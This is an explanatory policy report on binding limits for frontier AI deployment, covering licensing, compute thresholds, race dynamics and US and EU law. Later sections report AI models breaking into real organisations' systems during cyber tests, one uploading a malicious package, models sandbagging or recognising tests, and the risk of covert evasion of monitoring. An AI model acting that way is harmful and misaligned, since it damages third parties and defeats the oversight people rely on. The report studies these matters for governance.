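# Binding institutional limits on frontier AI deployment

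## What makes a limit on AI deployment binding

A binding limit on AI deployment is a rule about when a company or state may put an advanced AI model to use. An outside party can enforce the rule, and the company or state cannot waive it alone. Governments have long set such limits on drugs, aircraft and nuclear plants, but those on AI are new and few. Most of AI companies' commitments on dangerous models are in policies that the companies wrote and can rewrite themselves. The accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026 is also voluntary, though President Trump called it "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). California and the European Union have enforceable statutes, but much of the rest is still in draft.

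### Frontier models and the forms of deployment

These limits apply to frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the most capable level of their time. That definition is too vague to enforce, so legislators look for something they can measure. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025 and now in force, uses training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model (counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP). The statute's text, available in the online AI law archive AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. The heavier duties apply only to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), a proposal rather than a law, instead covers models whose abilities in risky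 domains approach or match the current frontier. Because the 10^26 threshold is fixed, the two methods will cover increasingly different sets of models as the frontier advances.

Deployment means putting a model to use. A developer can release a model to the public through an app or a programming interface, or restrict it to selected customers. It can also make the model open-weight by publishing the parameters for anyone to download. After that, the developer cannot withdraw the model, even if ordered to recall it.

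The developer can also keep the model and use it in-house. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes internal deployment as making a system available only within the organisation that built it. This can be riskier than external deployment, and nobody outside the company sees it. Companies often run "helpful-only" versions internally, built to comply with any request, and may let them write experimental code or launch training runs, which no outside customer's chatbot can do.

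Whether a rule covers internal use depends on its wording. Under SB 53, to "deploy" a model is to make it available to a third party, and lending it to an outside evaluator does not count. Internal use falls under separate duties. A large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, unless it sets another reasonable schedule. The federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill introduced in September 2025, would be weaker on internal use. Kwon and Casper found no enforcement mechanism in it for a model that never leaves the company. European law is less clear. Its duties apply when a provider places a model on the market, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* counts internal use as placing a model on the market if the model is used in processes that are essential to a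 product or service for others, or that affect people's rights in the Union. However, the Commission's guidelines are not legally binding, and *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) treats the matter as an open question.

### Seven questions for any limit

Whatever its form, a limit has to settle the following.

1. What triggers it?
2. Who decides whether the model may be deployed?
3. What happens if nobody decides?
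4. What evidence does the decision need, and who has to produce it?
5. What is the sanction?
6. Who reviews the decision?
7. Who can change the rule?

The trigger in SB 53 is the compute figure, plus revenue for the heavier duties. The developer decides whether to release a model, and no official has to review it first. The developer must publish and follow a safety framework, which is a written policy on which risks it tests for and what it will do at each level of risk. The evidence consists of summaries of the developer's own assessments, which it publishes before or at release. The sanction is a civil penalty, and the state's Attorney General has to sue for it, so a court reviews the case.

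Only the legislature can change the statute, but the developer can change its own framework, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. So the duty to have a framework and follow it is binding, but the level of risk at which the developer would hold a model back mostly isn't, because the developer can change that level on its own.

### Three defaults

Limits fall into three types based on the third question, what happens when nobody decides. A licence is permission that the developer must obtain before deploying a model. A statutory duty allows deployment if the developer meets conditions set out in the law. A stop order is a decision by a government or court to block, restrict or recall a model, which the developer may deploy until then.

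| | Licence | Statutory duty | Stop order |
|---|---|---|---|
| If officials do nothing | The model stays unreleased | The model ships, lawfully or not | The model ships |
| Who produces the evidence | The developer, before release | The developer, usually by the time of release | The government, before it can act |
| What a slow official costs | Useful models wait | Breaches go unpunished | Dangerous models stay in use |
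| Effect on open weights | Can prevent publication | Penalty may follow publication | Too late after publication |

American drug regulation is the familiar model for a licence. Companies must submit detailed trial protocols and results to the Food and Drug Administration before and during testing. Kwon and Casper contrast this with AI, where most obligations begin at external release. SB 53 and the EU's rules for general-purpose models impose statutory duties, and the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU rules with fines since 2 August 2026. The US export-control order that took two of Anthropic's models offline in June 2026 was a stop order.

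Proposals often combine these types of limit. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, calls for mandatory third-party testing of models above a compute threshold, covering cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The government could then block a model that presents unacceptable risks, or reverse its release. This is a statutory duty to test, backed by a stop order. One added clause requiring the developer to wait for an answer before release would turn it into a licence.

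### Why a promise may not hold

Why not leave limits on deployment to the companies, several of which have asked for caution themselves? Suppose two competing labs, A and B, each have a new model whose dangers nobody has ruled out. Each lab can hold its model back or release it. The table lists A's payoff first.

| | B holds back | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A releases** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

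If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back too and 4 by releasing. If B releases, A gets 0 by holding back and 1 by releasing. Releasing is therefore A's dominant choice, better by 1 whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both release and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had held back.

A mutual promise to hold back doesn't change any of the four payoffs, but a penalty for releasing does. If each lab is certain to pay a penalty p for releasing, releasing yields 4 − p against a cautious rival and 1 − p against a rival that releases, while holding back still yields 3 and 0. For any p above 1, holding back is the better choice whatever the rival does, so neither lab releases and neither has to pay the penalty.

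This is the prisoner's dilemma, and people in the industry describe their position in similar terms. Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed a July 2026 petition for a way to slow development, saying that no lab could do so alone under "intense competitive pressure" (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

Anthropic's record is the best evidence that competitive pressure can lead a company to abandon a real commitment. Its first safety policy, in 2023, committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In February 2026 the company dropped that pledge. One executive said that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases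 AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The change broke no rule. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by someone at the company, points out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had said in the text that it might.

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary document that the company's own board can amend. Its firmest promises to delay a highly capable model depend on rivals. Anthropic will delay as needed if it has clear evidence that it is ahead, or strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make a strong case for safety. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* similarly lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards and OpenAI judges that certain other conditions are met. Conditional promises are sensible for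 a lab that fears holding back while a rival releases, but they weaken once a rival has released.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the pace of research, not release, at three labs that compete for a commercial prize and share the risk of catastrophe. Each lab counts only a third of the danger its own speed adds but keeps all of the head start. It therefore accepts another month of delay only if that cuts cumulative hazard by at least 8.3 percentage points, whereas under a common rule a cut of 0.25 points would be enough. In this model, a voluntary pledge to keep to the common pace would not hold, because each lab would gain by speeding up again. In the baseline scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent with racing and 6 percent under the common rule. Gan took the 75 percent as an assumption from a worked example, so the gap matters more than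 either figure.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time and watch each other's progress. A disaster would end both firms' profits for good. When the hazard is low, racing is an equilibrium and lasting joint restraint is not. At intermediate levels, the firms may race or hold back, depending on what each expects of the other. At high levels, universal racing is no longer an equilibrium, and restraint can hold without government involvement. So if release endangers the labs themselves badly enough, the payoff of 4 for releasing alone shrinks and the dilemma can disappear.

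Two things weaken that hope. First, labs can hide their capabilities for a while before deploying them, which makes restraint harder to sustain. Second, the firms in this model hold back only for fear of losing their own profits, so they have no reason to hold back when a danger falls on the public and leaves them in business.

The table also assumes that the labs are better off when both hold back. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) used a game in which unsafe development dominated in each round, as releasing does here, but two unsafe players earned 2 each per round and two safe players only 1. Over the whole race, each player could expect 59 if both always played safe, and 68 times the chance of surviving the accumulated risk if both always played unsafe. Both therefore do better by playing safe only if that risk exceeds about 13 percent.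 Below that level the players have no dilemma, and any case for a limit has to rest on harm to other people.

### What the two-lab example leaves out

The penalty in the example was certain, but real violations may go undetected. A lab that expects to be caught with probability q will weigh q times the penalty, so that product must exceed 1. If the chance of detection is one in four, the penalty must exceed 4. Internal deployment is harder to detect because no customers are there to notice it.

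If the penalty binds A but cannot reach B, a rival outside the jurisdiction, A holds back and gets 0 while B releases and gets 4. Without the rule, each would have got 1. American officials make this argument about China. Axios's *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes a Treasury official as saying, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause". This is a serious objection to a limit that stops at the border. It is weaker against limits on uses where a rival's head start matters little, and it depends on the assumption that the rival would choose the same way whatever one does oneself.

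The table also leaves out payoffs to the public. Suppose each release is worth b to people outside the two labs. The total payoff is 2 + 2b if both labs release and 6 if both hold back, so the penalty makes the world worse off if b is above 2. If release harms outsiders, b is negative and the case for the penalty is stronger than it would be based on the labs' payoffs alone. Much of the disagreement about AI regulation comes from different views of the sign and size of b.

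Finally, regulators make mistakes. Suppose d is the probability that an agency penalises a lab that released, and e is the probability that it wrongly penalises one that held back. Deterrence depends on the difference between them, so the penalty has to exceed 1/(d − e), and no penalty is large enough if the agency cannot tell the two kinds of lab apart. An agency that catches 80 percent of violators but also punishes 20 percent of labs that held back needs a penalty of about 1.7, while one that made no mistakes would need just over 1.

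### Do binding rules fix today's mistakes in place?

The main objection to binding limits is that regulators often lack the information to get complicated trade-offs right, and that the effects of a technology are hard to foresee until it is too late to manage them easily, a problem known as the Collingridge dilemma. Amodei, who now wants binding rules, grants that both points weighed heavily in 2023 and 2024, when new laws ran a high risk of imposing pointless paperwork and missing the real dangers.

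Anthropic's experience with its own thresholds partly supports the objection. Its 2023 policy tied stricter safeguards to preset capability levels. When Anthropic (2026) restructured the policy, it explained that these levels had proved far more ambiguous than it had expected. Once its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high. Longer studies took so long that stronger models were out before they finished. Had a statute contained those thresholds, officials would have had to enforce them without being able to tell whether a model had crossed them. Yet the same commitments pushed the company to build better filters against weapons-related requests, and it judged that stage of the policy a success.

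A rule can be binding and still be open to later revision. Lawmakers can, for example, start with disclosure requirements and add restrictions as evidence comes in. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* presents SB 53 as a way to build the evidence for later regulation "without freezing a technology". Amodei has similarly moved from supporting transparency laws in 2025 to supporting a power to block models now, and he reserves stricter measures for the case where AI comes to resemble weaponizable nuclear material.

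A law can also provide for its own revision. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. The legislature would still have to make any change. Amendments that a California State Assembly committee proposed to an earlier bill, SB 1047, would have let a new state agency itself update the definition of a covered model from 2027. The governor vetoed that bill in 2024.

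Under both designs, the developer cannot revise the rule, so the rule would remain binding even as it changed. The designs differ in how quickly the rule can be revised and in how exposed it is to pressure, since an agency that can tighten a definition without a vote can usually loosen it the same way.

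## Thresholds: when a limit applies

Every limit needs a trigger, a condition that determines which models it covers. Lawmakers and companies have tried four: training compute, performance on capability tests, expected harm, and developer size. A developer knows its revenue and planned training compute before training starts, but it can test capabilities only once a model exists. Expected harm has to be estimated because nobody can observe it.

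### Counting training compute

For most language models, a short formula gives the training compute C to a good approximation:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training run. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. About two of these, a multiplication and an addition, go toward making a prediction, and about four go toward working out how the parameter should change.

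Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly the figure for Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024. That is above the 10^25 threshold in the EU's AI Act and below the 10^26 threshold in California's SB 53 and several other US laws. The AI Act and SB 53 are both in force. The AI Act requires the developer of such a model to evaluate and reduce its "systemic risk" and report serious incidents, while SB 53 does not classify it as a frontier model.

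Even this simple count is open to dispute, because some models use only part of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion per token. For its 14.8 trillion training tokens, counting the active parameters gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, well under the EU threshold, while counting all of them would give 6 × 10^25, well over it. The active count is the right one because it matches the operations the chips perform, but a careless drafter could easily use the total.

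The bigger problem is that developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a capability that took 10^26 FLOP takes 10^26 / 3^2, or about 1.1 × 10^25, two years later. About five weeks after that, the compute needed falls below the EU threshold of 10^25 too.

Threefold a year is close to the best-known published estimate. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) compared models published between 2012 and 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold fall each year. At that rate, performance that first took 10^26 operations would take 1.3 × 10^25 two years later. The paper's 95 percent interval for the halving time is 5 to 14 months, so the two-year figure could be between 3.6 × 10^24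 and 3.0 × 10^25.

Those data measure how well models predict text, not whether they can do anything dangerous, and they end before AI did much AI research. In August 2026 Anthropic estimated that AI had sped up its research by somewhat less than a factor of 2, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Efficiency may not improve in proportion to research speed. If it did, and the halving time dropped to four months, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today could be matched with 1.6 × 10^24 in two years.

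As training budgets grow, more models cross a fixed threshold, including some that are ordinary by then. As methods improve, developers can reach the capability that worried lawmakers while staying below the threshold. Raising it would exempt more of the ordinary models, but would also make it easier for developers to reach that capability without crossing it.

Distillation, in which a developer trains a small "student" model on text generated by a large "teacher", makes it even easier to stay below a compute threshold. Suppose the 400-billion-parameter model above generates 5 trillion tokens for a student with 40 billion parameters. Training the student takes 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. Generating the text takes about 2 operations per parameter per token, or 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Even if the law counts both, the total is about half the EU threshold, although the teacher was far above it. Students can also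 perform well. In January 2025 DeepSeek fine-tuned smaller existing models on about 800,000 samples produced largely with its R1 model, and one with 32 billion parameters beat OpenAI's o1-mini on several benchmarks.

Training compute also excludes the compute that users later use to run the model. The 400-billion-parameter model could reason for a million tokens about a single problem using 8 × 10^17 FLOP, about one part in 45 million of its training compute. The extra reasoning may determine whether the model solves the problem, but it doesn't change the model's legal status.

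### Company size and expected harm

A company's size is easier to establish than its models' abilities, and a threshold based on size doesn't become outdated as training methods improve. It also covers everything the company builds, including models it doesn't release. Ball and Ramakrishnan, in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), argue that the trigger should be based mainly on the company, using measures such as its spending on AI research.

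A revenue threshold, like the one in SB 53, can miss a well-funded laboratory that sells nothing. Investors valued Safe Superintelligence, a company founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, at $32 billion in April 2025, when it had no product. Research spending would be a better measure for such a company, but it would still miss a small firm that distils a larger firm's model. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, lists which companies to cover among the design choices California still faces.

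In principle, a limit should be based on expected harm, since compute, capability and size matter only because of the harm they might cause. Expected harm is calculated by multiplying the probability of each bad outcome by its severity. Suppose one analyst gives a model a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of causing a disaster that kills 10 million people, for an expected toll of 100 deaths a year. A second analyst puts the chance at 1 in 10 million, for an expected toll of 1. If the law restricts models above 50 expected deaths a year, the analysts will disagree about whether this model should be restricted, and years of safe operation would not show which of them was right.

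*Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) sensibly recommends using risk estimates to help decide where to set capability thresholds, and then relying mainly on the capability thresholds. Lawmakers still use harm in definitions. SB 53, for example, defines catastrophic risk in terms of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The harm threshold in Anthropic's draft federal bill would have a larger role, and *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that critics fear it is too high.

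### From a test result to a decision

Capability thresholds come mostly from the companies' own safety frameworks, such as OpenAI's voluntary Preparedness Framework. In the April 2025 version, a model reaches the "High" level in biology if it gives people with only basic relevant training meaningful help, beyond what the tools available in 2021 offered, in creating known biological or chemical threats. In cybersecurity, a model reaches "High" if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up attacks, either by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities.

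The process from test to decision is similar for both. Staff start with automated tests, such as questions about laboratory procedures or exercises in breaking into simulated networks. If the results suggest that the model might reach the threshold, they look more closely, for instance with expert testers or trials comparing novices who have the model's help with novices who don't. An internal Safety Advisory Group reads the results and judges whether the model has reached "High". If it has, the group reviews the proposed safeguards and advises the company's leaders, who decide whether to release the model. A board committee oversees them.

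Both thresholds are qualitative, so the people applying them must judge what counts as "meaningful" help or a "reasonably" well-defended target. In both fields, OpenAI has had to decide without a clear result. It treated ChatGPT agent as "High" in biology in July 2025 and GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" in cybersecurity in February 2026. Each time it said that it lacked definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold and was acting as a precaution. This was prudent but optional, and a company that wanted to release quickly could have concluded from the same results that the model was below the threshold.

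A threshold also helps only if the safeguards it triggers work. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in the classifiers that screen for dangerous requests. The company had to raise its past rating of the risk that its models would help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, though not above "low".

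Tests can miss capabilities as well. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI agents, ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before Anthropic released the model in June. It hoped to get a quick upper bound on the model's capabilities. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that every public model METR had tested had failed, and METR could not set the bound without more hard tasks. Based partly on a small amount of extra information from Anthropic, METR still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

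A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test, either acting more carefully than usual or deliberately doing badly (sandbagging). In a March review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) warned that such awareness might have weakened the results of the company's alignment tests. More tests of the same kind won't solve this, because a model that recognises one may recognise the rest.

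### METR's review of the August risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is probably the fullest public case that a developer has made from such evidence. It is 186 pages long and covers the company's models as of 15 July. One part deals with misalignment, which here means the danger that a model with wide access inside an organisation would tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions, for example by altering the results of safety research. Anthropic rated this risk "low", up from "very low" in its previous report.

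Much of the argument depends on the first of its eight claims, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to get around oversight unnoticed. If that is right, severe misalignment would have left traces, and Anthropic had found no traces of misalignment that severe. The company adds that its monitoring would probably stop most of the remaining dangers before they led to catastrophe. It also lists ways it could be wrong, including that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

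*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gave METR's assessment in October. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

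A clean test result is much less reassuring if the tests miss most severely misaligned models. Suppose that, before any testing, a model has a 10 percent chance of being severely misaligned. If the tests would catch 90 percent of such models and never raise a false alarm, a clean result cuts the chance to about 1 percent. If they would catch only 30 percent, a clean result cuts it to about 7 percent. The developer cannot tell from the clean result alone which case applies. Limited capability, the reason METR did accept, is the one most likely to disappear with the next few models.

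METR had similar doubts about an easier question, whether AI was automating AI research. METR (2026) reviewed the February report's section on this and found that the evidence did not support Anthropic's "very low" risk rating. A staff survey was too small and coarse, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR still accepted the rating because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. Officials deciding before release would not have had most of this evidence.

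By the summer, Anthropic was close to its threshold, which was roughly a doubling of the pace of AI progress compared with the pace before AI helped. Its public August report put the speed-up below 2. The private version, according to Brinsa, added that the company plausibly exceeded 2 overall, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that the July models had already crossed the threshold. Outsiders can't easily check, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers, as METR disclosed in the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

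### The stage at which a limit attaches

Another problem is that a model can do harm before it is released, as several did in 2026.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. The safeguards used in released models were off, as is standard in such tests. In one case Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, though it found no attempt at concealment.

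In a separate case, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access while testing whether it could retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The model went beyond the test's scope in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Meta and Google have also confirmed that their models entered real companies' systems during tests, as CNN and The Indian Express reported in August and September.

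Accounts differ on how much these cases reveal about the models. Anthropic told Congress in a letter that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", but later walked that back. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes them to a failure of operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Both explanations are probably needed, because better isolation would have prevented the break-ins, and a more careful model would have stopped when it saw signs that the targets were real.

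A rule on public release would not have prevented any of this. A rule that made release depend on a clean test record might also have failed. One of the break-ins involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026, a month before Anthropic released the model. Anthropic missed it in its first scan, which covered about 141,000 transcripts, and found it only in August while gathering transcripts for METR. It then searched a broader set of about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as bad.

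| Stage | What the developer knows by then | What a limit at this stage could prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Planned compute, its own size | Training a model that it cannot contain |
| First tests with tools | Actual compute so far, little about capability | Break-ins during tests |
| Internal use | Early test results | Sabotage or escape inside the company |
| Release to customers | Fuller tests, experience from internal use | Misuse by customers |
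| Publication of weights | Possibly experience with customers | Misuse that no recall can stop |

Internal use deserves its own limit because a company's most capable model may be unreleased. As of the date covered by the August report, Anthropic's most capable model was the unreleased "Model 2", which was slightly stronger overall than Mythos 5. Anthropic reviews models before using them internally, but under its own policy. Mowshowitz reports that the policy advocate Nathan Calvin complains that the company's separate compliance framework has no binding provisions on internal deployment, and that Amodei has defended the framework as necessary for flexibility. Outside scrutiny of internal use is new. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was a pilot study of the risks from agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all of which took part voluntarily.

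Different limits should take effect at different stages. Rules on isolating a model should apply before anyone lets it use tools, even in a test, while rules on customer misuse need not apply until release.

### Compute as a filter

The break-ins also strengthen the case for compute thresholds, despite their faults. A capability threshold cannot determine how to contain a model while its capability is still being tested. That decision has to be based on something known before testing, and compute and company size are the obvious candidates.

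Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) defends compute in this limited role, using it to identify models that deserve a closer look and leaving the choice of precautions to other evidence. The threshold can then be set well below the level at which anyone expects danger, because a false alarm leads to a round of tests and some careful isolation, not a ban. Hooker's *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) objects that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly. This objection is close to decisive against using 10^26 alone to decide whether a company may release a model. It is weaker against using compute as a filter, but it still has force because nobody has to test a model that falls below the threshold.

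Models trained on biological data can fall well below a general compute threshold. Evo 2, a 2025 model trained on DNA sequences, took about 2 × 10^24 FLOP to train, a fifth of the EU threshold. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set a reporting threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of its general threshold of 10^26. Regulators therefore need other ways to cover risky models, such as a lower threshold for risky kinds of data or automatic coverage of any model distilled from one already covered.

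The EU's AI Act already works partly like this. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, but the provider can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, based on criteria such as its capabilities and number of users, and can change the threshold without new legislation. It will need to be able to change the threshold because the margin a fixed one provides is temporary. If a capability becomes dangerous in models trained with 10^26 FLOP, a threshold of 10^25 gives a little over two years' margin at the 2.8-fold rate, and just over one year if the pace doubles.

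The wording of the capability trigger can determine whether a model is covered. If the research speed-up estimate of 1.97 has a standard error of 0.3, there is about a 46 percent chance that the true figure is above the threshold of 2. A law that covers a model only when the best estimate reaches 2 would exclude this one. If the law instead covers every model unless the developer is 90 percent sure that the true figure is below 2, coverage starts at an estimate of about 1.6.

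The second wording is better for the gravest risks because it gives developers a reason to build more precise tests, while the first gives them a reason not to test too carefully. But the second would also restrict harmless models whenever the tests were too easy to measure a model's abilities, as METR's were with Mythos 5. Developers of those harmless models would have to wait for someone to write harder tests.

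## Licensing: approval before release

As of December 2026, no US law requires developers to get a licence before releasing a frontier model. The US government has a voluntary review, which at least one former White House adviser considers improvised licensing. China has required something close to a licence since 2023 for AI services offered to the public.

### The steps of a licence

After training a model that crosses the legal threshold, a developer would apply to the licensing authority, describing the model, its safeguards and how it would be deployed. An application to serve a few selected customers should need less evidence than one to serve everyone.

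The developer then submits its evidence, which would include test results, its safety framework and a written argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. Anthropic's August risk report shows roughly what that argument might look like. Because the developer has to prove its case, inconclusive results count against release. A licensing law could thus require the caution that OpenAI chose voluntarily with ChatGPT agent.

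Next, the authority or an accredited laboratory runs its own tests. The testers need more than a customer's access. They would want a version without safeguards, to see what the model can do, and the planned release version, to check whether the safeguards work.

The authority can then approve the release, refuse it, or approve it on conditions, such as serving only vetted customers or keeping certain filters switched on. The law also has to set a deadline for the decision and specify whether a missed deadline counts as refusal or approval. If the authority is understaffed, automatic refusal would hold up every model, while automatic approval would let every model through after a waiting period.

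After release, the developer reports incidents and the authority checks that the developer is meeting the licence conditions. An inspector might have noticed the eleven-month gap in Anthropic's classifiers before the company did. The licence lapses after a set time or when the developer substantially changes the model, and the developer must then apply for renewal. A substantial change is hard to define because new tools or longer reasoning can make a model more capable without further training. If the model proves more dangerous than the authority thought, the authority revokes the licence and the developer must switch the model off.

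Drug approval follows nearly the same steps, but much more slowly. The Food and Drug Administration aims to decide on most new drugs about ten months after it accepts an application. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and Mythos 5 four months later, so a ten-month review of an AI model would often end after its successor was ready. A drug is also a fixed molecule that a company tests for a stated use, but customers use a general-purpose model in ways that nobody listed in the application. The model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

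Nuclear licensing relies on engineers being able to calculate the risk. They estimate the chance of damage to a reactor's core from the known failure rates of pumps, valves and power supplies, and the US regulator then licenses the reactor for up to 40 years. Nobody has comparable failure rates for AI models. Nuclear licensing is a better guide to when AI developers should need permission. A nuclear operator needs it before building a reactor, and the break-ins by AI models during testing in 2026 showed that approval at release can come too late.

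### From licences to compulsory tests in Congress

Licensing entered the debate on frontier models in 2023. *Frontier AI Regulation*, published that July by Anderljung and colleagues, some of them at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed safety standards, registration and reporting, and ways to enforce compliance. It presented licensing as more preventive than enforcement after the fact, which can only punish a bad release. A licence would be required for wide deployment of a frontier model, and possibly for its development, but only where other approaches looked inadequate.

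In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, turned the idea into a short outline for legislation. An independent oversight body would license companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. To hold a licence, a company would have to maintain programmes for risk management, testing before deployment and incident reporting. The body could audit applicants and, by implication, refuse them a licence, though the outline had no criteria for refusal.

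A 2024 bill led by Senator Mitt Romney was narrower. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations that were either general-purpose or designed for fields such as biology, nuclear development or cyber operations, according to the text in AGORA's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024). An office in the Commerce Department would have reviewed their safeguards. In *CAIP Applauds the Romney-Led, Bipartisan Bill to Address Catastrophic AI Risks*, the Center for AI Policy welcomed the bill's presumption of approval as friendly to business. The office would have had to justify refusing a model, whereas under an ordinary licence the developer has to justify approval.

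Hawley and Blumenthal's September 2025 bill no longer contained a licence. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy. Developers of systems above 10^26 operations would have to take part or face fines of at least $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. They would have to submit information before deploying a model, but the bill sets no standard the model must meet, so a developer that supplied everything the department asked for could release a model that had done badly in the tests. The department could still slow a release by asking for more material, since deployment is lawful only if the developer complies.

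MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) calls the bill an exciting step because it creates an institution that later governance can build on. That is plausible, since a department that already had the staff and the models could begin refusing releases soon after Congress authorized it to. Until then, the public would depend on developers to act on bad evaluation results.

Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, proposed two bills in 2026. One of them, July's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, would require a provider to give the National Security Agency (NSA) a frontier model's weights, and the software needed to run it, at least 21 days before putting the model on the market. *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*, an analysis by the law firm King & Spalding, describes this as part of the first federal mandate for access before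 release. After testing the model, the NSA would offer security guidance, which the provider could ignore.

Failing to give access would cost a provider at least $100,000 a day, or $36.5 million a year. The largest developers could easily pay that minimum. Before suing, the Attorney General would have to give the provider seven days to fix the violation, which would require both withdrawing the model and handing it over. The government could therefore demand a model's withdrawal if the NSA had not seen it, but the NSA's findings would not be grounds for that demand.

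Warner's second bill, written with Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii, is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act. It would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to set enforceable technical standards and security controls, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). Developers would need safety plans. They would have to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release and report incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if there was an imminent threat to national security.

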